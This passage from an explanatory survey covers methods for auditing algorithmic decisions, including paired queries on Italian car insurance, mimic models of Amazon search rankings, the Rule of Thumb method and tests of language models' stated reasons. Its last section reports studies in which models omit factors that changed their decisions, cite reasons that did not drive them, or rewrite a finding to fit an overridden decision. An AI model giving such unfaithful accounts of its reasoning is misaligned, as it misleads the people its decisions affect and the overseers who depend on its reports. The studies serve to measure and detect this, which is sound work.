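The first and third kinds of flaw shifted the model's log-odds by 1, which would change a predicted risk from 50% to 27% or 73%.

The language model GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, in separate sessions. It could write code to submit invented patients to the model it was auditing, but saw only the predictions. Its instructions listed the three kinds of problem to look for but did not mention that flaws had been planted. A program judged its reports by rules that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance.

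GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs on flawed models, and in 68 of those 69 it listed that flaw first. The three failures all involved the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. The three runs on each model always agreed, so they count as only 24 independent cases, and the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is 80% to 99%. A purpose-written program that also used only queries found all 24 flaws. Its developers knew which kinds of flaw to expect and gave it a list of established risk factors, so the comparison favours the program.

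False alarms were the main weakness. Of 1,089 reported problems that the researchers could check, 655 failed their test, which required an average effect of at least 0.25 in log-odds. Of these 655, 412 were real effects at least half as large as reported but below the threshold, 79 held for at least 5% of patients, and 164 could not be found in the model. Even on clean models, 21 of 24 runs reported at least one problem. This kind of auditor is therefore useful for suggesting faults, as long as a program then checks each suggestion with further queries.

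The test also made querying much easier than it is with most deployed systems. The auditor received exact scores and could submit large numbers of patients at once with one piece of code. With this much access, reading the model's parameters added little. GPT-6 Astra wrote a formula to approximate each model. For the two clean neural networks, the formulas reproduced 94.7% of the variation in scores when it could only query the models and 95.1% when it could also read their parameters.

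### Audits of live prices

The Italian car-insurance audits show what outsiders can learn by querying a commercial site. EU law forbids insurers to use gender in setting premiums, and the Italian insurance supervisor has asked them not to use country of birth, but insurers may still collect both. Paired queries suit these rules because they test whether the price changes when only gender or only country of birth is changed.

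Customers can no longer easily compare quotes for different birthplaces themselves. In AlgorithmWatch's *Costly birthplace*, a driver explains that the insurer's system already holds his personal information under his tax code, so he cannot see what someone born elsewhere would pay.

For *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance* (2021), Fabris, Mishler and colleagues entered 2,160 invented drivers on a popular comparison site in July 2020 and collected 19,608 quotes from nine companies. They grouped the queries into 180 blocks of 12. Each block covered every combination of two genders and six birthplaces and kept everything else the same. They submitted each block in random order, usually within one session, so that price changes over time would not look like discrimination. For 71 blocks, they repeated the first query at the end as a control.

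Rondina and colleagues repeated the audit in January 2024 with a larger set of invented drivers. This table compares the cheapest quotes for otherwise identical drivers.

| Comparison | Within €5, 2020 | Median difference, 2020 | Within €5, 2024 | Median difference, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Rome instead of Milan | 23% | +€10 | 25% | +€8 |
| Born in Naples instead of Milan | 27% | +€27 | 10% | +€29 |
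| Woman instead of man | 78% | €0 | 89% | €0 |
| Identical queries | 93% | €0 | 98% | €0 |

Birthplace clearly affected prices in both years. In 2020, drivers born in Ghana and Laos were quoted a median of €57 and €56 more than those born in Milan. Only 69 citizens of Laos lived in Italy, so insurers can hardly have based that surcharge on their own claims data. One insurer had earlier defended using birthplace as a proxy for where a driver got their licence. This reason cannot explain the surcharge at the one company whose own website the researchers also tested. Its form asked when the driver had come to Italy, and the invented drivers had arrived two years before getting their licences.

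The gender results show that an average can hide differences in individual quotes. Neither men nor women were quoted more at the median, but in 2020, 22% of the pairs that differed only in gender had quotes more than €5 apart, compared with 7% of identical queries. Sometimes the woman was quoted more and sometimes the man was, so the differences largely cancelled out in the average.

The audits cannot fully explain what caused these differences. In the 5% of pairs most unfavourable to women in 2020, the company with the man's cheapest quote was missing from the woman's results 84% of the time. The large differences therefore seem to come mostly from which companies appeared, not from the same company quoting different prices. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) makes the same point about social media audits, where outputs reveal effects but give only a limited understanding of the mechanism.

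The medians also describe the researchers' test drivers, not Italian motorists. In the first audit, a third of the planned profiles were of 18-year-olds, and drivers with very bad claims records were as common as those with good ones. This does not weaken the evidence that insurers used birthplace, but multiplying the median surcharge by the number of foreign-born drivers would not give a valid estimate of the total harm.

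Paired queries are harder to design when prices may depend on the customer's account history. For Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride*, 174 volunteers checked Uber and Lyft prices on dozens of routes in March and April 2026, requesting trips between the same two points at almost the same time. A letter from Senator Lee's office cites a median gap of roughly 50% across the routes.

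Uber's *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) replies that these were different trips, whose prices differed because market conditions change from moment to moment and not because of personalisation. Repeated requests from the same account at the same short intervals would help test this by showing how much prices vary when the customer stays the same. If prices varied much more between accounts than within them, market conditions would be a poor explanation. That still would not show which facts about a customer affected the price, because two real people differ in too many ways.

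An auditor can create accounts with controlled histories instead. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) notes that researchers may have to misrepresent themselves to the system, and often to hide that the accounts are fake so that the results stay realistic. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) uses AI agents to operate such accounts on a live platform. Automation makes large tests easier, but invented histories still may not represent real customers. Regulators can also order companies to provide information. On 28 October 2026 the US consumer protection agency, the FTC (2026), ordered nine airlines, ride-sharing companies and food-delivery firms to provide detailed information about personalised pricing.

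### Whether the answers come from the real system

A query tests whatever system answers it, which may not be the one that makes the final decision. A comparison site, for example, could change insurers' prices before showing them. Fabris and colleagues checked this by collecting 288 quotes directly from one insurer's website in December 2020. Drivers born in Ghana were quoted a median of €213 more than those born in Milan, compared with €243 more for the same insurer on the comparison site five months earlier, so the insurer was responsible for most or all of the difference. The audit did not go beyond quotes to test what happened when someone tried to buy a policy.

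A provider that recognises the auditor can answer from a different model. Yadav and colleagues point out that queries alone cannot detect this, and suggest that a trusted third party could hold the real model and answer the auditor. Without such a third party, the auditor needs some real decisions for comparison. If the substitute model disagrees with the real one about 5% of applicants, resubmitting the details of 59 randomly chosen past applicants has about a 95% chance of exposing it. A provider could evade this check by looking up past applicants and repeating their original decisions, while using the substitute for everyone else. Auditors can make that harder by submitting the details of people who have not yet applied and comparing the answers with the decisions those people later receive.

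The provider may also change its model after an honest audit. Yan and Zhang call an estimate manipulation-proof if it remains accurate for every model of the known kind that would give the same answers to the auditor's queries. A random sample does not guarantee this. Suppose the provider can set each person's decision independently, and the auditor has queried half of one group. The provider could then change its decisions about the other half and move the group's approval rate by up to 50 percentage points without contradicting any answer.

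The four queries to the credit model are manipulation-proof, because only one table in which a "yes" never hurts fits their answers. If the lender later changed any label while respecting that rule, at least one of the four answers would also change, and an auditor who repeated the queries would notice. This protection can require many more queries. Yan and Zhang give an example in which a handful of random queries estimates the gap to within 25 points, but a manipulation-proof estimate requires querying a fixed share of one group, however large the group is.

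Ajarra and Basu consider a provider that falsifies some of its answers when the auditor's current estimate looks unfavourable. Their method still works if the probability of a false answer to any comparison stays below one half, although it needs more queries. A provider that always answers from a fairer model than the one it uses would not meet this condition.

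## Auditing from recorded decisions alone

The auditors of Italian car insurance could invent a driver and see what price she would be quoted. A seller on Amazon can see where the site ranks existing products, but she cannot resubmit a rival's product under a different brand name to see whether its rank changes. A researcher with a file of past loan decisions is limited in the same way. So are many regulators under Article 74 of the AI Act, which according to Rawal and colleagues usually gives them datasets and outputs but no right to try new inputs.

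Records are enough to compare approval rates between groups, but not to run LIME, SHAP or anchors on the system itself. The usual workaround is to train a second model on the records and query that instead.

### Mimic models

A mimic model is a model that an auditor trains on a system's recorded decisions and then studies in its place. The auditor

1. collects past cases, with the features she can observe and the system's output for each,
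2. trains a model on most of them to predict the output from the features,
3. checks how often the model's predictions match the system's outputs in the remaining cases, and
4. runs SHAP or LIME on the model, which she can query without limit.

As Rawal and colleagues point out, the result can be wrong because the mimic doesn't behave like the system, because the explanation doesn't match the mimic, or both. Suppose the mimic and the system disagree about 28% of people, and a simple rule that explains the mimic gets the mimic's label wrong for 5% of all people. With only two possible labels, the rule is wrong about the system's label for between 23% and 33%. A better explanation method could reduce the 5% to zero, but the rule would still be wrong about the system's label for 28%.

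Even a mimic that matches every recorded label can give the wrong explanation. The small credit model and the version that swaps payments and postcode fit the same recorded labels, but their SHAP values give different main reasons for the refusal. Recorded scores would show which formula the lender used. For example, an applicant outside postcode A with a clean payment record and no steady income scores 0.3 under the lender's formula and 0.1 under the swapped one.

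A mimic also has to be accurate about whatever the audit measures. When Hartmann and colleagues compared a mimic with the language model it copied, they separately checked its individual scores, its ranking of texts, and its estimate of the gap between groups. An auditor who needs to measure the gap should not rely on a low average error in the individual scores.

Years before they contributed to Rule of Thumb, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) described simplified models in *Explaining Explanations in AI* as useful for teaching professionals what a complex system will do and how it might break. They also cited the statistician George Box's maxim that all models are wrong but some are useful.

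### The Markup's audit of Amazon

The best-known mimic in this literature comes from The Markup, an American newsroom that wanted to know whether Amazon favours its own brands in search results. *How We Analyzed Amazon’s Treatment of Its “Brands” in Search Results* (2021) describes how the reporters ran 11,342 popular searches on 21 January 2021, from addresses in Washington, D.C., without logging in. They kept the 3,492 searches whose first page included at least one of Amazon's own brands or a product sold exclusively on Amazon. The reporters could choose the search terms, but not the products or their features, so they could not test the effect of a brand directly.

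| Type of product | Share of all products shown | Share of top spots |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon brands and exclusives | 5.8% | 19.5% |
| Competing brands | 76.9% | 20.8% |
| Sponsored products | 17.3% | 59.7% |

Amazon's products might have earned their position by being better or more popular. To check, the reporters removed the sponsored products and compared the first and second remaining products on the same page, which gave them 1,415 pairs. They then trained a random forest of 500 decision trees, each at most three splits deep, to predict which product in each pair Amazon had put first.

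The forest used seven features: the differences in star ratings and in numbers of reviews, whether each product was an Amazon brand, whether Amazon sold it, whether Amazon shipped it, whether it was among the most clicked products, and a random number as a control. It picked the right product 73.2% of the time. Removing the brand feature reduced its accuracy to 63.5%, while removing any other feature reduced it by at most 3.3 percentage points. A model using only the brand feature was right 70.7% of the time.

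This is good evidence that the brand predicts the ranking, but the reporters could not rule out every other cause. They left out price because package sizes varied, and had no data on returns or on how often shoppers clicked on each result. If Amazon's products tended to be cheaper, any effect of price would appear as part of the effect of brand.

Amazon replied that it does not favour its store brands in search, and described listings labelled "featured from our brands" as merchandising placements rather than search results. This label appeared on 83.9% of the Amazon products in the top spot. If Amazon's description is right, the forest was modelling both a search algorithm and a separate promotion. The distinction makes little difference to a competing seller who loses the top spot. The Markup counted these listings because Amazon's own page code placed them among the search results.

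The US Federal Trade Commission later made the same accusation in an antitrust lawsuit, as The Markup's *Amazon Ranks Its Own Products First, FTC Lawsuit Says* (2023) reports. According to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027*, the trial will start on 29 March 2027.

### Five mimics of the same ranking

The Markup published its data and code as *Amazon Brands and Exclusives*, so others could repeat the analysis. Rawal and colleagues trained five mimics on the same product pairs. Two were random forests, one with The Markup's settings and one with the software's defaults. The other three were logistic regressions, which add up weighted features and convert the total into a probability. Two of these strongly penalized large weights, one with an L1 penalty and the other with an L2 penalty.

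The table shows each mimic's accuracy on test data and how it divides importance among five of the seven features. The forests and the regressions calculate importance differently, so the order within each row is more meaningful than comparisons between rows.

| Mimic | Accuracy | Amazon brand | Reviews | Stars | Sold by Amazon | Random number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, The Markup's settings | 0.69 | 0.853 | 0.055 | 0.021 | 0.052 | 0.010 |
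| Forest, default settings | 0.69 | 0.255 | 0.246 | 0.122 | 0.082 | 0.233 |
| Logistic regression, default | 0.71 | 0.650 | 0.042 | 0.068 | 0.177 | 0.027 |
| Logistic regression, L1 | 0.72 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, L2 | 0.69 | 0.587 | 0.032 | 0.084 | 0.245 | 0.018 |

The SHAP and LIME explanations of the five mimics also differed. This is another case of predictive multiplicity, and Rawal and colleagues conclude that it undermines audits based on mimics. A company could train a different but equally accurate mimic and attribute an unwelcome finding to the auditor's choice of model.

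The Markup's main finding holds despite this objection, because all five mimics rank the brand first. The mimics disagree about the remaining features, and the records contain little evidence about those. The most accurate of the five uses only the brand. Rawal and colleagues computed explanations for 283 pairs, a fifth of the data. On a test set of that size, an accuracy of 0.70 has a 95% margin of error of about five percentage points, so the results do not show which mimic is best.

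The forest with default settings is also a poor alternative. It gives the random number almost as much importance as the brand, although the reporters generated that number themselves, so it cannot have influenced Amazon's ranking. By default, the trees in such a forest can keep splitting the data until they have memorised individual training cases. The auditor could detect the problem from the random number's importance, but not from accuracy alone.

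In its published method, The Markup reports three measures of how much each feature mattered: the effect of removing it, how well it predicted the ranking alone, and the forest's built-in importance score. The brand mattered most on all three. These are not SHAP values, although Rawal and colleagues write that The Markup relied on SHAP.

### How Rule of Thumb works

Rawal and colleagues propose a method that needs only the recorded cases. Rule of Thumb looks for one function per feature, such that adding up the functions' values gives a reasonable prediction of the system's output, whichever features happen to be known. For a person x and any set J of known features, the prediction is

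F(G + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ))

where the sum runs over the features in J. G is the starting point when nothing is known about the person, and fⱼ(xⱼ) is the importance of feature j having the value xⱼ. If the records contain scores, F leaves the total unchanged. If they contain labels, F converts it into a probability. An importance of +1 then raises a probability of 50% to 73%.

To train the functions, a program

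1. takes a recorded case,
2. hides some features at random, keeping each with probability p,
3. predicts the system's output from the features that remain, and
4. adjusts G and the functions to reduce the error, then repeats the process with other cases.

Hiding inputs at random during training is called dropout, a common technique for neural networks. The program only has to sample the possible sets J, so training takes about as long as fitting an ordinary sum of functions. After training, explaining a case means looking up the importance of each of its values. For text, the features are words or parts of words. Another language model turns each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the same formula turns every embedding into an importance.

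The three features in the small credit model are independent. If the records contain scores and the program minimises squared error, the importance of a value is the average score of people with that value, minus the overall average of 0.40. The table compares this with SHAP for two applicants who have missed payments and live outside postcode A.

| Applicant | Method | Income | Missed payments | Postcode | Predicted score | Actual score |
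|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | Rule of Thumb | +0.20 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Steady income | SHAP | +0.175 | −0.10 | −0.075 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| No steady income | Rule of Thumb | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| No steady income | SHAP | −0.175 | −0.10 | −0.025 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The postcode affects the score only for people with a steady income, and SHAP gives it more weight for them. Rule of Thumb gives it −0.05 for everyone outside postcode A, whatever their income, because each of its functions depends on a single feature.

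Rule of Thumb trains a model on a system's recorded outputs, as a mimic does, so it is better understood as a mimic with a restricted form, although Rawal and colleagues present it as a way to explain a system without one. Its advantage is that the importances are part of the model, so nobody has to approximate them with SHAP or LIME, but the model can still differ from the system.

The restricted form leaves less room for dispute. Under suitable conditions the training problem has only one best solution, so two auditors with the same records and settings should get the same importances. But auditors could still choose different values of p, more flexible functions or different embeddings, and a company could contest those choices.

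### The "sold by Amazon" finding

On the Amazon data, Rule of Thumb usually ranks the brand first and often ranks "sold by Amazon" second. Rawal and colleagues call this a new insight that the mimics had hidden. They read it as a sign that Amazon may also promote other companies' products that it sells itself over the same products sold by independent merchants.

The evidence for this is weaker than for the brand. Two of the logistic regressions had already ranked "sold by Amazon" second, and The Markup had found it the best single predictor after the brand, with 61.5% accuracy. Yet removing it from The Markup's forest reduced accuracy by only 0.8 points, slightly less than removing the random number did. One likely reason is that Amazon sells almost all of its own brands itself, so the seller adds little to a model that already includes the brand.

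An auditor could check this with the existing records by looking only at pairs in which neither product is an Amazon brand. If the product that Amazon sells still comes first more often, the seller predicts the ranking independently of the brand. This would not show that Amazon ranks the same product higher when Amazon sells it, because each pair contains two different products.

### Tests on court cases, film reviews and CVs

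Rawal and colleagues tested whether Rule of Thumb picks out sensible parts of a text by applying it to the language model for Indian court appeals. Law students had marked the passages they considered important to each judgment. The researchers trained Rule of Thumb on the model's predictions in 401 cases and used it to explain the predictions in another 101. They measured agreement with the students by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a marked passage receives a higher importance than an unmarked one. Longer passages counted for more in this measure.

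| Method | Agreement with the students |
|---|---|
| Rule of Thumb | 0.77 |
| SHAP | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.65 |
| LIME | 0.62 |
| Random importances | 0.47 |

On a second measure of agreement, Rule of Thumb and SHAP scored almost the same, at 0.77 and 0.76. Neither score shows which method describes the model better, because the students marked what mattered to the judgment. If the model had relied on something irrelevant, a faithful explanation would have disagreed with them. The researchers reduced this problem by dropping every case that the model had predicted wrongly, but a model can also rely on irrelevant details when it predicts correctly. They acknowledge in a footnote that the test measures only agreement with the students.

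The test also gave Rule of Thumb embeddings from the model it was explaining, which an outside auditor would not have. A second test, on film reviews, is closer to a real audit. GPT-4.1-nano classified 1,600 reviews as positive or negative, and the embeddings came from a separate, openly available model. The agreement between Rule of Thumb's importances and the passages people had marked was 0.72, compared with 0.50 for random importances.

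Rawal and colleagues used the method to examine information that the CV filter had never received. They added each candidate's race, gender and political orientation to the records and found that these attributes had almost no importance for predicting who passed. An earlier study of the same task reached a similar result by changing names and political affiliations on otherwise identical CVs. LIME and SHAP could not have tested these attributes, because they can only assign importance to a system's actual inputs.

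Rule of Thumb is also fast once it is trained. On the court cases, the first explanation took 1,160 seconds and each later one took less than 0.1 milliseconds, so all 101 took about 20 minutes. At its average speed, SHAP would take 37 hours for the same cases. The difference matters less for small tables, where an auditor can easily wait for even the slowest method. Explaining 283 Amazon pairs took 0.6 seconds with Rule of Thumb, 22 seconds with LIME and about five minutes with SHAP.

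Rawal and colleagues also tested models built to mislead explanation methods. Rule of Thumb was far more likely than LIME or SHAP to identify the feature these models actually used.

### Predicting an output and changing it

SHAP and Rule of Thumb can disagree about a case even when both are working correctly. In an example from Rawal and colleagues, a model predicted a 23.5% risk of diabetes for a 30-year-old woman. Her age raised the prediction according to SHAP and lowered it according to Rule of Thumb.

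"Importance" means different things in different methods. LIME and the common version of SHAP measure sensitivity, or how changing a feature changes the output. Rule of Thumb measures prediction, or how much an observer should revise her estimate of the output after learning the feature's value. A feature can be important in this second sense even if the system never reads it.

Suppose a lender approves everyone with a steady income and refuses everyone else. Half the applicants have a steady income. Of these, 90% own a car, compared with 10% of the others. The lender never asks about cars, but the auditor's records include car ownership. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the correlation between income and car ownership is r = 0.8. Minimising the squared error then gives an applicant with both a steady income and a car these importances:

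- income: 0.5 × (1 − pr²)/(1 − p²r²)
- car: 0.5 × r(1 − p)/(1 − p²r²)

| Chance p of keeping a feature in training | Income | Car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.40 | +0.24 |
| close to 0 | +0.50 | +0.40 |

Income predicts every decision, so car ownership adds nothing if training never hides a feature. But if training sometimes hides income, car ownership is the best remaining predictor, and Rule of Thumb assigns it importance. At p = 0.5, car ownership gets more than half as much importance as income, although buying or selling a car would never change a decision.

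The original version of SHAP has the same property, because it averages over people who share the applicant's known features. With full access to the lender's model, this version would assign +0.30 to income and +0.20 to the car. The interventional version would assign 0 to the car, which is correct as a measure of sensitivity.

These records can show which feature the lender used, because one in ten applicants with a steady income has no car, and the lender approved all of these applicants. An auditor who finds a surprising importance score for a feature should therefore compare cases that differ in that feature but match on the others. If every applicant with a steady income owned a car and nobody else did, no analysis of the records could show which of the two features the lender used.

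In another experiment, Rawal and colleagues altered a diabetes dataset so that age was uncorrelated with the disease. Rule of Thumb then gave age almost no importance, while SHAP and LIME gave it some. The researchers consider this an advantage of their method for scientific discovery, where the aim is to learn about diabetes. It is less clearly an advantage in an audit, because a model can use a feature that is uncorrelated with the outcome to correct another feature, and an auditor would want to know about that.

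### Interactions and missing cases

An additive formula can miss a feature whose effect depends on another feature. Suppose a bank refuses every application in which the home address and phone number belong to different regions, and approves the rest. There are two regions, and all four combinations of address and phone number are equally common. Knowing only the address or only the number doesn't help predict the decision, so Rule of Thumb gives both an importance of 0, even though changing either one would always reverse the decision.

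The auditor would notice that something was wrong here because the formula would predict decisions no better than chance. She should therefore report how well Rule of Thumb predicts cases outside its training data. Rawal and colleagues tested it on images that GPT-4o-mini had labelled as cats or dogs. They used 5,000 images in total and report that the formula matched 97.6% of the labels in the test set. An auditor should be more cautious if the formula matches only 70% of a system's decisions.

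No accuracy test can reveal cases that are missing from the records. Suppose staff at the small credit model's lender discourage people from applying if they have missed payments and live outside postcode A. Six of the eight kinds of applicant remain, and the lender approves those with a steady income and refuses the rest. A mimic that used only income would match every recorded decision, and Rule of Thumb would give payments and postcode an importance of 0. But the lender would have refused a discouraged person with a steady income, and would have approved them if they had either had no missed payments or lived in postcode A.

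The Amazon records are selective too. They cover only desktop searches from one city by users who had not logged in, and only pages that included an Amazon product. They also omit changes between January, when The Markup collected the rankings, and February, when it recorded who sold each product. That gap probably matters little, because in a later check of 2,103 product pages over about three months, fewer than 5% switched between Amazon and another seller.

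### Legal questions that need a causal answer

Some legal questions concern only the pattern of decisions. A claim of indirect discrimination can begin with evidence that an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage, whether or not the system uses group membership as an input. The provider may then have to justify the rule. Recorded decisions can provide that evidence, and Rule of Thumb can help because it accepts features outside the system's inputs, such as group membership.

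Other questions are about what would have happened if one feature had been different. For example, the records alone can't show whether an insurer broke the EU ban on using gender to set premiums, because a feature correlated with gender could produce the same pattern. An explanation under the GDPR also has to describe the procedure "actually applied", so a lender that cited car ownership in the example above would be giving a false reason. The same problem applies to refusal notices in the United States. An importance from Rule of Thumb can suggest what to investigate here, but someone with access to the system has to test it.

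Self-preferencing, in which a platform favours its own products or services, is harder to classify. The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms from ranking their own services more favourably than similar services from others. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) found that Google Search had broken this rule. The Commission's press release, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), gives the fine for this breach as €460 million. According to PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*, the Commission considered that it did not have to prove any effect on competition.

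Rawal and colleagues argue that Rule of Thumb suits such cases because the Act does not strictly require a causal link. They are right about the link between the ranking and harm to competitors, but calling a ranking "more favourable" still implies something about its cause. If a platform's own products came first only because customers preferred them, the platform would have a good defence, and an auditor without sales data could not refute it. The platform has those data and, as PPC Land notes, must demonstrate under the Act that its compliance measures work. A strong association in the public rankings can therefore justify asking the platform to explain it, even if it cannot prove the cause.

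## Language models that state their own reasons

When a large language model screens CVs or sorts insurance claims, its input is free text with no fixed list of features, so an auditor has to decide whether to vary a word, a sentence or a fact that appears in several places. The model will also write a reason for its decision if the prompt asks for one.

A language model's stated reason for its output, which researchers call a self-explanation, is easy to obtain and reads well. LIME, SHAP and Rule of Thumb, which Rawal and colleagues applied to a CV filter, calculate an explanation by comparing a system's outputs for many inputs, whereas a self-explanation is further output for a single input. The model generates it word by word, as it generates the label, and nothing in this process guarantees that the stated factors are the ones that determined the label.

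*Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of language models that assess CVs, gives an example of a model's stated reason changing along with its decision. After an internal user requested an override, the model moved a candidate from "reject" to "shortlist". The CV was the same, but the model also changed its finding on the required qualifications from "not met" to "met" and gave a new explanation to match. One example cannot show how often this happens.

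### Testing a stated reason on a CV

Suppose a language model screens applicants for an office manager's job. It rejects a woman called Maria and writes, "The candidate has no experience of managing budgets." An auditor with query access can test this stated reason with paired queries like those researchers used on the Italian car-insurance site. The auditor edits Maria's CV, submits each version 100 times and asks for a reason every time.

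| Version of the CV | Passes out of 100 | Reasons that mention the edited fact |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | – |
| Adds a line about managing a budget | 70 | 65 |
| Adds an equally long line about a first-aid course | 24 | 3 |
| Changes "Maria" to "Mark" | 38 | 0 |

The line about first aid is a control, because almost any edit might move the pass rate a little. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, found that models' decisions can shift when only a CV's presentation changes. The budget line raises the pass rate by 46 points more than the control does, with a 95% margin of about 12 points, so the stated reason names a factor that affects the decision. But the name also shifts the pass rate by 18 points, with the same margin, and no stated reason mentions it, so Maria would read a true sentence about budgets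 without learning about the effect of her name.

The repetitions are necessary because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, both a model's answers and its reasons can differ between runs. Fewer repetitions are enough to detect a large effect. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) sampled 30 responses to each version of a prompt. In one case, a model misdescribed what a piece of code did in 26 of 30 responses, but in one of 30 after two variables were renamed. An AI agent ran the experiments, which cost roughly $1–2 for each behaviour it investigated.

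Small effects are much harder to detect with a single CV. If the pass rate is near one half, estimating the difference between the two versions to within four percentage points takes about 1,200 runs of each. Submitting many different CVs in two versions each gives a more precise estimate of the average effect for a similar number of queries, but it doesn't show whether the name affected Maria's result.

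The auditor should also use the provider's own prompt, because asking for a reason may change the decision. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,100 CVs, with and without a request for reasons, and reports that the request may amplify bias. If a provider asks for reasons only after a complaint, the prompt that produces those reasons might have led the model to a different decision.

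A model's stated reason can mislead by omitting a factor that changed the decision or by citing one that did not. A model that always listed every factor would score perfectly on a test that checked only for omissions. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the correlation between whether a factor changed the decision and whether the reason mentioned it. Training raised this correlation in two small models from near zero to as much as 0.664. However, a model trained on one kind of inserted text, such as random words, improved little or not at all on another, such as a user's opinion.

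Supplying a fact that the model called missing does not always work as clearly as it did in Maria's case. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) tested this on six small models choosing between answers to quiz questions. In one of three experiments, adding the missing fact to the rejected option's profile changed the choice significantly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence to the same profile. The other two did not establish this effect.

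### Hints that models do not mention

Research on factors that models omit from their stated reasons began with quiz questions, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts, such as attributing an answer to an authority. The cues systematically shifted the models' answers but did not appear in their written reasoning.

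Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the idea to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The researchers inserted six types of hint into multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the answer. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Both models date from early 2025, so these figures do not describe current systems.

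Young repeated the test on 12 models with public parameters, using 498 questions. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Three methods of identifying acknowledgements in the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

In a separate keyword count from the same study, about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. This result matters more for people who receive decisions, because a rejected applicant would normally see only the final answer. Keyword searching is crude, but that is unlikely to account for such a large difference.

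Hint tests become less useful as models improve, because capable models are less easily swayed by misleading cues, which leaves few cases to examine (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*). A planted quiz hint is also a poor substitute for the facts that might influence a hiring decision.

### Omitted factors in hiring, loans and advice

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) searched more realistic decisions for factors that a model's stated reasons omit. One language model read 30 applications and proposed factors that might matter. The researchers then generated versions of many more applications with and without each factor, and submitted them to the model under test. They reported a factor if it shifted the approval rate significantly but the model's reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

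Tests on 1,336 CVs showed effects of about three to five percentage points that the models did not mention in their reasons. Five of the seven models favoured women, and five favoured applicants with names or affiliations associated with Black Americans. In a loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. The model gave different decisions on one pair of otherwise identical applications, describing the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the refusal and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the approval.

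All seven models date from 2025, and the direction of the effects may not hold elsewhere. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 CVs. The average estimate was 1% to 3% higher for the male version in all ten combinations of model and evaluator role. An auditor therefore has to test the deployed model on its actual task.

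A model can also pass the test for omitted factors while treating demographic groups differently. Arcuschin and colleagues found few unmentioned effects in Grok 4.1 Fast, partly because its stated reasoning openly included applicants' demographics. Mentioning demographics makes differences in treatment easier to find but does not remove them.

In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. Each model matched 100 invented clients to financial advisers and named the three client features it said had most influenced its choice. The researchers then changed one feature at a time and recorded how often the choice of adviser changed. In 57.6% of responses, at least one uncited feature had a stronger effect than the weakest of the three cited ones. When the models rated the risk of prompts instead, the figure was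 25.8%.

The comparison for advisers is harsh because it sets the strongest of 15 uncited features against the weakest of three cited ones. With that many features and only three runs for each, chance alone will sometimes give an uncited feature the higher score. The risky prompts usually had at most one uncited feature to compare, which may explain part of the difference between the two figures.

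More reasoning reduced some omissions. In another version of the adviser test, the researchers kept one feature, masked the others and checked whether the model still chose the same adviser. An uncited feature did better on this test than a cited one in 76% of responses from GPT-5.4 without reasoning, and in 40% at its high reasoning setting.

### Whether stated reasons help predict decisions

Omissions do not make a stated reason worthless, since it may still help someone predict how the model will treat similar cases. Mayne and colleagues tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. A second model saw one decision and predicted the first model's decision on a similar case, once without the stated reason and once with it. The researchers calculated

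gain = (accuracy with the reason − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If the reason raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own reasons also helped about two to four points more than reasons written by a different model that had made the same decision. This small advantage suggests that stated reasons contain some information about the model that wrote them, beyond a plausible argument about the case.

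These are averages, and individual reasons can mislead badly. For 5% to 15% of the predictions, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the reason. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

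Direct experiments can be a better guide to why a model made a choice than the reasons it states. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) examined 314 cases in which a model's stated main factor differed from the one researchers had inferred from its choices. Removing the stated factor changed the choice in 36.0% of cases, compared with 59.2% for the inferred factor.

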